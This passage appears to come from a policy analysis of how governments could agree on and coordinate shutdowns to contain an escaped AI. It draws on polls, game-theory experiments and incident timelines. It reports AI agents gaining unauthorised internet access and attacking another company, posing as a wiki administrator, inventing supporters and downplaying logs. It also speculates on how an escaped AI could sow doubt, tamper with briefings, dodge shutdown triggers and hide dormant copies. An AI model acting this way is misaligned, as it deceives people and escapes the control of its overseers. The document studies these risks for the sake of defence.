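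Now suppose both people think the company would raise a false alarm half the time, because danger impresses investors. The likelihood ratio falls to 2, and the announcement raises their estimates to only about 33% and 2%. The announcement is the same and the danger may be just as real, but the first person is now doubtful instead of nearly certain, and the second has barely changed their mind.

| What they think of the company | Likelihood ratio | First person (from 20%) | Second person (from 1%) |
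|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm 5% of the time | 20 | 83% | 17% |
| False alarm 10% of the time | 10 | 71% | 9% |
| False alarm half the time | 2 | 33% | 2% |
| False alarm half the time, and silent about half of real dangers | 1 | 20% | 1% |

In the last row, the alarm provides no evidence of danger, because the company is equally likely to raise it whether or not the danger exists. Someone who believes that AI companies both exaggerate and cover things up could reasonably ignore everything they announce.

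Repeating the alarm would not help, because a company that was exaggerating would repeat it too. An alarm from a second company helps less than it seems if both would benefit from the same regulations. If an independent investigator whom both people trust then confirmed the danger, with a likelihood ratio of 20, the distrustful pair would move from 33% and 2% to about 91% and 29%. A company can also make its alarm more believable by accepting a loss that a company with nothing to report would avoid. If that convinced the pair that the company would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time, they would reach 71% and 9% without the investigator.

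The second person remains below 30% even after a source they distrust raises the alarm and a source they trust confirms it. Their support for a shutdown therefore depends partly on how certain they want to be before acting.

### What the polls asked

Three polls of Americans in the autumn of 2026 found widespread worry about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. The other two polls surveyed adults across the country. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was released on 30 September. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

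| Poll | What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
| Quinnipiac | Which is more worrying, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it | 52% people, 33% agents |
| Quinnipiac | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none |
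| Quinnipiac | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows AI down | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC | The speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |

These questions don't measure whether people believe that a particular incident happened, or that an AI caused it without anyone's instructions. The 73% who are concerned about human survival have agreed to very little, because someone who thought the chance of disaster was 1% might well be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" cause one, as might someone who thought it was 20%. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether respondents believe OpenAI's agents attacked another company on their own, and whether they would accept a week without online banking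 to stop such an attack.

The July attack also seems to have had little effect on general opinion. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March, before any of the summer's incidents became public. The question was about daily life, so people may have become more afraid of a runaway AI without changing their answer. But treating the autumn figures as a reaction to Hugging Face would be a mistake.

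Most Americans are more afraid of what people will do with AI than of what AI agents will do, which is troubling for anyone hoping to persuade the public that an escaped AI is dangerous. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) also worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. If a government announced that an AI was attacking hospitals and that nobody was directing it, many listeners would probably look for the person behind it. Low trust in AI companies' leaders would make this worse if one of them had to make the announcement.

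### The response in Washington

American politicians of both parties responded to the July attack. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, briefed colleagues on the incidents and wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI were Republicans. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives, and Lieu cited the attack as a reason for it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, they introduced it a day after the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had reportedly told American diplomats to play down talk of an American "kill switch" for technology. Foreign governments may fear that Washington would switch off technology they rely on, so such a law could alarm countries whose help the United States would need.

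The alarm grew in September. On the 8th a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies and countries to cooperate in slowing development and for more outside observers at the companies. Amodei warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the proposal for outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

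John Kennedy, a Republican senator, then asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block (Anadolu Agency, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, saying Congress first needed to understand the subject better (Bolt, *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, 2026). Because no vote took place, the episode provides almost no evidence of how many senators believed in the danger.

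On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new federal department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Less than a week later, senators from both parties who had been negotiating a more moderate bill were unsure whether they could even introduce it before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

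President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage, but he had not dismissed the risks entirely. In June he signed an order creating a system for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, and in September his administration agreed with Beijing to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. A president could fully accept that AI is dangerous and still refuse to slow down alone. More evidence of the danger would not remove that objection, but a credible promise from China to slow down too might.

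The AP-NORC poll found that two-thirds of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had decided few races, but that strong legislation had become much more likely. Any such bill would still need the president's signature. By the election, 15 weeks after OpenAI's admission, none of the kill-switch bills had seemed close to passing.

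### False alarms and party loyalty

If no AI has taken over the internet by September 2027, many people will remember Amodei's warning as a false alarm, even though he wrote only that it could happen. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took a similar risk in November, when he predicted very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

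Research on weather warnings suggests that false alarms do cause harm. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A typical difference in that share (one standard deviation) was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths, likely because people who had experienced several false warnings were slower to take shelter.

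False alarms may reduce trust less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, published in 2015 as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, volunteers used forecasts to decide whether to treat roads for ice. More false alarms made them trust and follow the advice only somewhat less. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved their decisions more than slightly reducing false alarms did.

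People in tornado country hear enough warnings to learn how often the warnings are right. Nobody has that experience with escaped AIs, so each early alarm would have more effect on whether people trust later ones. A government could protect its credibility by announcing, for example, a 30% chance that an AI had escaped and explaining what investigators would expect to find within two days if it had. If they found nothing, the government could withdraw the warning without having been wrong. But many people might not act on a 30% chance.

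Who gives the warning may matter as much as its wording. In Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), American students judged welfare proposals mostly by which party supposedly backed them, even when this meant supporting something they would otherwise have rejected. They denied that the party had influenced them. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula's *Party Cues in the News* (2021) traced much of the growth in Republican scepticism about climate change to news coverage that increasingly featured Democratic politicians calling for action.

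AI had not yet divided Americans neatly along party lines in 2026. The sharpest Senate clash over AI was between two Republicans, and most supporters of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. But about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. If leading politicians took opposite sides on whether an AI had escaped, that gap could widen within days.

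In surveys of almost 13,000 people in seven countries, published in 2022, Alexandra Flores and colleagues presented COVID-19 policies as coming from one party, from both parties together, or from neutral experts. People supported the policies more when both parties or experts proposed them than when one party did. An alarm about an escaped AI would therefore probably persuade the most people if the leaders of both parties gave it together with technical officials. They would have to agree among themselves first, which takes time, and a leak in the meantime could let one side label the event a hoax.

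### An AI that argues against its own existence

An escaped AI might try to persuade people that it did not exist or was harmless. It would not have to invent much, because it could quote real people who think AI companies exaggerate and point to real safeguards that somebody had turned off. It also would not need to convince everyone, since doubt within one indispensable government or cloud company could delay a response.

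Experiments with ordinary chatbots indicate that AI can change people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Talking with a model changed people's views considerably more than reading a short message from one, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. The most persuasive set-up shifted people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade and telling it to use plenty of facts increased its persuasiveness much more than tailoring its arguments to each person. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

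Real elections may be harder to influence. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for candidates before national elections. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters around 10 points. Americans probably had firmer opinions about Trump and Harris than they would have about an unfamiliar AI in the first hours of an emergency.

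The closest experiment to an AI denying its own existence comes from *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026). Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for or against it. With its safety training removed, the model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the ordinary version gave similar results. Participants also trusted AI more after conversations in which it promoted the theory. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to spread false beliefs, but an escaped AI would have no reason to follow that instruction.

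A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. A government could in principle use AI systems to answer its citizens' doubts, since over a billion people already use them. But those citizens would have just heard that an AI was deceiving the world, and some would reasonably refuse to trust another AI's answers.

All these experiments used volunteers who had agreed to a conversation and paid attention to it. An escaped AI would have to get the attention of busy people and compete with governments, journalists and other AI systems. The participants also faced no consequences for the opinions they gave. Nobody has tested whether an AI could talk a minister with expert advisers out of a shutdown.

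AI agents have already tried to deceive people in smaller ways. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents were using an old German-language wiki as a message board. According to a passage quoted by Moody, some of them posed as the wiki's administrator, using an account name that looked identical but had a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin "e". Moody adds that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. The AISI agent that invented supporters for its code used a similar deception. These agents were trying to finish tasks, and none is known to have campaigned to convince the public that it did not exist.

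An AI that wanted to create doubt might find it easier to influence the people who brief a leader than to influence the leader directly. Officials would probably use AI models to summarise logs and intelligence reports. METR did this in its investigation, and its agents sometimes played down what they read. If an escaped AI could slip misleading text into those records, it could influence a briefing without speaking to anyone. Officials could guard against this by having people read a sample of the original records and by not using any model related to the suspected AI.

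## Deciding to act before everyone agrees

When a government has to decide whether to act, some of its officials will probably still doubt that an AI has escaped or that it is dangerous. They don't need to be certain to act, just as people don't need to expect a fire to insure their houses. If an escaped AI could do enough damage, a government could reasonably shut down data centres even when one probably hasn't escaped.

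### How likely the danger has to be

Suppose a shutdown would cost a government C, and an escaped AI would do damage of L if the government did nothing. The shutdown's effectiveness, e, is the share of that damage it would avert, which depends partly on what other governments do. The government puts the probability of the danger at p.

If the government does nothing, it expects to lose p × L. If it shuts down, it pays C whatever happens and still expects to lose p × (1 − e) × L. Shutting down is better when

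C + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p > C / (e × L)

In an invented example, one government estimates that a shutdown would cost $2 trillion and avert half of a $100 trillion loss, which is a little less than the world produces in a year. Its threshold is 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. A second government agrees about the cost and the effectiveness but thinks the AI would do only $5 trillion of damage, so its threshold is 2 / (0.5 × 5), or 80%.

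If both governments put the probability at 30%, the first should shut down and the second should not. Further evidence that the AI exists would justify a shutdown by the second government only if it raised that government's estimate to 80%. Evidence that the damage would reach $15 trillion would justify a shutdown at 30%, because it would lower the threshold to 27%.

Suppose other countries leave their copies of the AI running, so that the first government's shutdown averts only a tenth of the loss. Its threshold rises to 2 / (0.1 × 100), or 20%. The second government should not act even if it is certain of the danger, because it would pay $2 trillion to avert $0.5 trillion of damage. If the first government puts the probability at 10%, it would join a general shutdown but would not begin one alone. If every government is in that position and expects the others not to act, none will.

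Governments can lower these thresholds before any AI escapes by making shutdowns less harmful. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic containment if they know their country can get through it, and gives priority to food, medicines and electricity. Governments could make these preparations without agreeing on anything about AI. If the preparations halved the harm from a shutdown, the two thresholds would fall from 4% and 80% to 2% and 40%.

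### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the government must decide now, but often it could wait for more evidence. Suppose the first government puts the probability at 10%, and a two-day investigation would settle the question. Shutting down at once has an expected net benefit of $3 trillion (10% of $50 trillion, minus the $2 trillion cost). A government that waits pays for the shutdown only if the danger turns out to be real. If a shutdown after two days would still avert half the loss, waiting is better, with an expected net benefit of 10% of $48 trillion, or $4.8 trillion. But if the AI would spread so much in those two days that a shutdown would avert less than 32% of the loss, the government should act at once.

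The rule also treats every loss as a sum of money that someone could later repay. A government can end an unnecessary shutdown, but it may never be able to remove an AI that has established itself in systems the country depends on. This is a reason to act at a lower probability than the rule suggests, but not a decisive one, because a shutdown can also cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient while a hospital's computers are off.

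Research on climate change suggests that it can be a mistake for officials to wait until they know how far an AI has spread. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, show that greater uncertainty about warming means greater expected damage, provided that damage grows faster than warming. Suppose the damage from an AI grows with the square of the number of data centres it has reached, and ten data centres would mean 100 units of damage. If the true number is equally likely to be zero or twenty, the average is still ten, but the expected damage is 200 units. If damage levelled off as the AI spread, uncertainty would lower the expected damage instead.

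Sometimes nobody can estimate the probability of the danger. Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, found that a dislike of unknown odds justified a higher carbon tax in their climate model. The argument is weaker for a mass shutdown, because nobody knows the odds of its effects either.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

Governments that want to act together still have to decide how much each should do. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied this with 400 students in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. They could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a total for the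 group and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

Of the 20 groups of students who knew they needed 150 chips, 18 avoided the loss, while all 20 groups who knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200 failed. Sixteen of those 20 bought too few chips to have any chance, and the other four had at most a one-in-five chance. The groups that did not know the exact number proposed more chips than the others, about 166 against 150, but then bought about half as many. At least three-quarters of their members gave less than they had pledged.

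When the threshold is known, each person's share is essential to reaching it. A student who holds back five expensive chips saves less than €5 but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back one expensive chip saves €1 and makes the loss at most one percentage point more likely. That costs the student at most 15 cents on average, plus the 5 cents the student would have earned from contributing the chip, so every student has a reason to hold back.

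*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested how precisely a group needs to know the threshold in order to cooperate. The theory predicted that cooperation would collapse once the range of possible thresholds was wider than about 16 chips. The experiment used five ranges, with ten groups for each.

| Chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
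|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so they are not a second confirmation. The three rows between them fit the prediction well.

With an escaped AI, the threshold would be the number of machines that governments must clear to stop the AI from spreading back. If investigators establish that copies are running in exactly four countries, each of the four knows that the effort will fail unless it shuts down its copies, but if nobody knows where the copies are, each country can hope that its contribution won't matter. A reliable count of the copies could therefore make countries much more likely to cooperate.

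Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not keep groups from succeeding in the 2012 experiment. Ten of the successful groups knew only that each member stood to lose between €10 and €20. But even €10 was more than the €6 cost of a fair share of the chips. Governments, by contrast, might disagree about whether the damage would exceed the cost of a shutdown, as the two governments with thresholds of 4% and 80% do.

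In a real emergency, better information might arrive halfway through. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people in Australia received $40 each and played ten rounds in groups of six. If a group contributed too little, its members lost 90% of whatever they had left. Some groups knew from the start that they needed to contribute $120, and others knew only that the figure lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower, either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132.

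The vaguer warning made little difference, but the more precise one raised contributions to about the level of the groups that had known the figure from the start. Seven of the ten groups that received the more precise warning reached $120, compared with three of the ten that received no warning, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. Only two of the seven gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

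All these players knew that the danger was real and that the experimenters were telling the truth about it. Governments facing a possible escaped AI would know neither, so they would probably find it harder to cooperate than the students did.

### Slightly different evidence

Governments that are almost sure of the same facts may still fail to act together. Economists study this problem with global games, in which each player has its own, slightly inaccurate reading of the same situation. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) begins with two investors, but the players could also be two governments considering a shutdown. Suppose that, for each government, a joint shutdown is worth v, shutting down alone is worth v − 1, and holding back is worth 0.

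If both governments know v exactly, they act when it is above 1 and hold back when it is below 0. When v is between 0 and 1, each does best by matching the other, so they might both act or both hold back.

Each government now gets its own reading of v, with a small random error. A government whose reading is just above 0 thinks there is almost a 50% chance that the other's is below 0, in which case the other will certainly hold back. The first government would then lose nearly 1 by acting, so it holds back too. A government with a slightly higher reading has to allow for that, so it also holds back. The same reasoning applies to higher and higher readings up to 1/2, and similar reasoning works down from 1. Each government therefore acts only if its reading is above 1/2. If v is 0.4 and the readings are very accurate, both governments know that they would gain from a joint shutdown, but neither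 begins one.

The turning point is 1/2 because a government with that reading thinks there is an even chance that the other will act. The same even odds can be used in the decision rule. If two governments both expect a $100 trillion loss, and a $2 trillion shutdown by each averts half of it if the other joins and a tenth if not, then at even odds the shutdown averts 30% on average. The threshold for acting is therefore 2 / (0.3 × 100), or about 7%. If each were sure the other would join, it would be 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. Between 4% and 7%, the two would do better to act together but don't.

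In a global game, doubt only means that governments need stronger evidence to coordinate, whereas in the electronic mail game a small doubt prevents coordination however strong the evidence is.

Morris and Shin also explain why markets sometimes react sharply when a central banker says something everybody already knew. Traders learn from the announcement what other traders have heard. For the same reason, a public warning about an escaped AI would carry extra weight, but so would a public false alarm or a respected scientist's public doubts about a true warning.

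### Measures that work whoever is responsible

A no-regret measure is a step worth taking whichever explanation of an attack turns out to be true. Smith and colleagues report that the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to isolate data centres that might be compromised, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

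Better defences are an easy choice because they help whether the attacker is China, criminals or an AI. Isolating data centres is harder to call a no-regret measure, because a government might well regret it if the AI turned out not to be in them and a hospital had been relying on them. The players wanted to know more about the side effects of emergency measures. They also thought the United States had little ability to shut down selected machines instead of all of them, and pointed out that many of its robots may come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to help.

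AI companies can take similar steps. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives them ten voluntary recommendations, including preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, notifying the government, and checking that containment works before restarting an agent. Following them should limit the damage, but would do little about copies already running on other people's servers.

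### Containment in stages

Measures beyond these would need better evidence, and a government could take them in stages. Gruetzemacher sorts them into three classes.

| Class | Scale | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating one system |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Shutting down cloud regions, cutting parts of the network, disabling robots |
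| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and factories, with harm to perhaps billions of people |

The decision rule supports starting with small measures. If isolating one data centre costs $1 billion and has a 1% chance of averting the whole $100 trillion loss, it is worth doing once the probability that the threat is real reaches 0.1%. Governments that could never agree on a Class 1 shutdown might agree to isolate one data centre within hours.

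How a government should move between classes depends on the kind of incident. If an AI is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating step by step, with each step approved at a more senior level, and keeping every measure in place until investigators confirm that the threat is gone. If systems are out of control but not deliberately resisting, for example because many agents are reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers are better. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading in a crash, and nuclear reactors have similar emergency shutdowns.

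Gruetzemacher notes that an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many. A government might therefore have to go directly from isolating one building to disconnecting whole regions. An AI that recognised the first step could also spread further before the second.

A measure that is easy to reverse can be lifted too soon. In July 2026, OpenAI took its compromised server offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests. Agents were on the internet again within a day. An AI that expected a shutdown could leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices and restart once governments relaxed their measures.

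Gruetzemacher suggests moving to a higher class once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what containment would do. That seems too late for an AI that is still spreading, because it may have copied itself to 10,000 servers without yet doing any damage. It seems better to compare the damage containment would do with the damage it could still prevent.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response, and that AI companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation.

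Three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France show the harm that could do. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had 15 to 20 senior officials in each country play cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

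Without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them, and acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. International negotiations were too slow. People were directing these attacks. With an escaped AI, the officials would also have had to debate whether it was acting alone.

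WHO's rules for reporting disease outbreaks are a possible model for triggers in an AI agreement. Countries must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza. They must report most other outbreaks within 24 hours if at least two of four conditions are met: the impact is serious, the event is unusual, it could spread to other countries, and it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. An AI agreement could similarly require a report of any model that is running on machines its operator did not authorise and cannot stop, even if it has done nothing harmful.

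In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) base eight criteria for escalating AI incidents on WHO's approach. Under these criteria, other countries would be alerted immediately if a developer lost control of a model, if somebody took its weights, or if it helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. By contrast, most reporting duties under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act begin only after harm has occurred. The researchers tested the criteria on ten incidents and found that five warranted an international response, two a lesser alert and three neither. The incident chosen to represent loss of control, which involved an autonomous agent, warranted only the lesser alert. The researchers picked the incidents and applied the criteria themselves, so the exercise is better at revealing gaps than at measuring how well the criteria work.

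Gomez and colleagues think it is right to act before any harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the harm. An escaped AI would probably meet the first and third conditions. But governments would argue about whether severe harm was likely, so they should try to settle this beforehand. For instance, they could agree that any model that passes a certain test of hacking ability counts as dangerous if it escapes.

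A trigger can also be too sensitive. Gomez and colleagues warn that escalation becomes meaningless if its conditions are always present. All seven signs in the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale had already appeared by February 2026, so a trigger based on any one of them would have gone off immediately and stayed on. Some real incidents also don't justify an emergency response. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website when it should have used a practice copy. An incident like that should be reported to the government, but it doesn't justify disconnecting a data centre.

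WHO's rules oblige countries to report, but hardly oblige anyone to respond, and most governments did very little after the emergency declaration of January 2020. An AI agreement should avoid this weakness, and could do so by requiring a modest first step once the trigger is met. For example, each government could promise to search its networks for clues on a published list and isolate any matching servers for 48 hours.

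Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, but the European exercises suggest that a crisis is too late to start negotiating. If both are right, the best time to agree on triggers is after a small crisis and before a large one. The months since July 2026 could well be such a time.

The United States and China have both made some progress. According to Hoefer, the White House's new task force on AI insisted in October that developers disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the disclosure process. China has had a unified emergency management system since the early 2000s, which *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) presents as a foundation for dealing with AI. A safety framework from a Chinese standards committee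 recognises loss of control as a risk and calls for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks. Both governments could therefore build a shared trigger into existing or planned systems, if they can agree on one.

### False alarms and misused triggers

A government that shuts down whenever the probability reaches 4%, and judges probabilities accurately, will do so unnecessarily 24 times out of 25. It still breaks even, because the 25 shutdowns cost $50 trillion in total and the one that was needed averts $50 trillion of damage, but voters would probably not tolerate a third shutdown.

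The decision rule leaves out the effect of one shutdown on the next. A false alarm makes people slower to obey later orders, much as the mistaken case for war in Iraq made later intelligence less believable. A government should therefore wait for stronger evidence before a large shutdown than the rule alone would require. This effect matters much less for the small measures in Class 0, because few people would notice them.

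The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 gives some idea of what a brief shutdown might do. The security company sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Some effects of a false alarm could be permanent. In RAND's exercise, some players thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could pose a risk, while others objected that the same machines might be needed to end the crisis.

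Automatic triggers can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the day if prices fell by 7%. It went off twice in four trading days, and regulators suspended it. Many analysts thought it had helped cause the falls it was meant to stop, because investors rushed to sell before the market could close. An AI that knew what would trigger a shutdown might hurry to copy itself first, or stay just below the threshold. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems by default if anyone tampers with the breakers. This is sensible against an AI, but a hostile state could then shut down a country's data centres by attacking their circuit breakers. Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic triggers for Class 2 measures, because a false positive would do too much damage.

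Governments could misuse a trigger too. Several have cut off the internet during protests and elections, and an AI emergency would give them a better excuse. A government could also avoid declaring an emergency that would embarrass a developer it had funded. Vague wording makes both kinds of misuse easier. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counts three proposals from California and Congress in November 2026 that assume somebody will be able to recognise an imminent catastrophe. None had become law by 23 November.

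Lawmakers could reduce these risks by making emergency powers lapse after a few days unless a court or parliament renews them. They could also prohibit anyone from using the powers without evidence from two organisations that keep separate records. Consulting a second source takes time, so this requirement suits a national shutdown better than isolating a single data centre.

### A few countries first

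A small group of governments could act without waiting for the rest. Suppose three countries host copies of an AI. Each expects to lose $100 trillion and would pay $2 trillion to shut down. A shutdown averts more of the loss if other countries have already cleared their machines, because fewer copies are left to spread back.

| Countries already acting | Share of the loss that one more shutdown averts | Probability at which joining is worthwhile |
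|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 20% |
| One | 0.2 | 10% |
| Two | 0.5 | 4% |

If the three governments put the probability of the danger at 25%, 12% and 5%, the first acts alone, the second follows and then the third does. If the first government's estimate is only 15%, none of them will act first, but it could still make a pact with the government at 12%. Together they would avert 30% of the loss, which is worth $4.5 trillion to the first and $3.6 trillion to the second, at a cost of $2 trillion each. Once they had acted, the third government would have reason to join at 5%, without any more evidence about the AI.

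Climate diplomacy offers a possible precedent. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) notes that many people saw the joint announcement by the United States and China before the Paris conference as a way to encourage less motivated countries. In a group experiment reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players did better when they could tell one another how they felt about their prospects. The messages helped willing players keep contributing when failure seemed close but had no effect on determined free riders. Negotiators may therefore achieve more by organising the governments that already want to act than by trying to convert sceptics.

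The coalition would still have to deal with countries that stay out and host copies of the AI. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that did not join. The coalition could similarly block network traffic from data centres that had not been checked. This would be quick and would limit the AI's spread, but a country that doubted the AI existed might see it as a blockade.

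Paying a reluctant country to join may be safer. If the third government put the probability at 3%, it would stay out, because its threshold is 4%. If the other two governments paid a third of its costs, about $0.7 trillion, its threshold would fall to 2.7% and it would join. The other two consider a $100 trillion loss 12 to 15% likely, and the third country's shutdown would avert half of that loss, so the shutdown would be worth at least $6 trillion to each of them.

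## Whether agreement can come in time

Even complete agreement is useless if the AI has already spread too far to stop. The response window is the time when a coordinated response could still contain an escaped AI. Nobody knows how long it would last, because nobody has yet had to contain one across several countries, but past incidents show how long governments and companies take to reach a conclusion and announce it.

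### Elapsed times in five cases

| Case | From | To | Days | Stage that took longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | Attack, 24 November 2014 | FBI blames North Korea, 19 December | 25 | Persuading private experts, some of whom still had doubts in January |
| SolarWinds | Disclosure, 13 December 2020 | US formally blames Russian foreign intelligence, 15 April 2021 | 123 | Noticing the intruders |
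| NotPetya | Attack, 27 June 2017 | Britain and the US blame Russia, 15 February 2018 | 233 | Governments deciding to accuse Russia together |
| COVID-19 | WHO hears of the outbreak, 31 December 2019 | WHO declares an emergency, 30 January 2020 | 30 | Acting on the declaration |
| OpenAI | Agents back on the internet, 8 July 2026 | OpenAI finds that it is responsible, 20 July | 12 | |
| | 8 July | OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | 13 | |
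| | 8 July | METR publishes its report, 26 August | 49 | |
| | Staff first see unauthorised internet access, about 26 May | 21 July | 56 | Understanding the warnings |

The intervals in the table start and end at different kinds of event, so they don't show who acted faster. The SolarWinds figure also leaves out the slowest part, which was the time before the security company FireEye detected an intrusion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government, dated the start of the campaign to September 2019, about 14 months before that detection (*SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response*, 2021). A later GAO report put the first breach as early as January 2019.

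In the NotPetya case, a lack of evidence doesn't seem to have caused most of the delay. Many private experts had already published the same conclusion when London and Washington announced theirs, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Russia to Blame for Last June's NotPetya Cyber Attack* (2018). With COVID-19, WHO declared an emergency and then took another 41 days, until 11 March, to first call the outbreak a pandemic. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the Independent Panel attributed this lost month to governments not understanding that the declaration was WHO's highest level of alarm.

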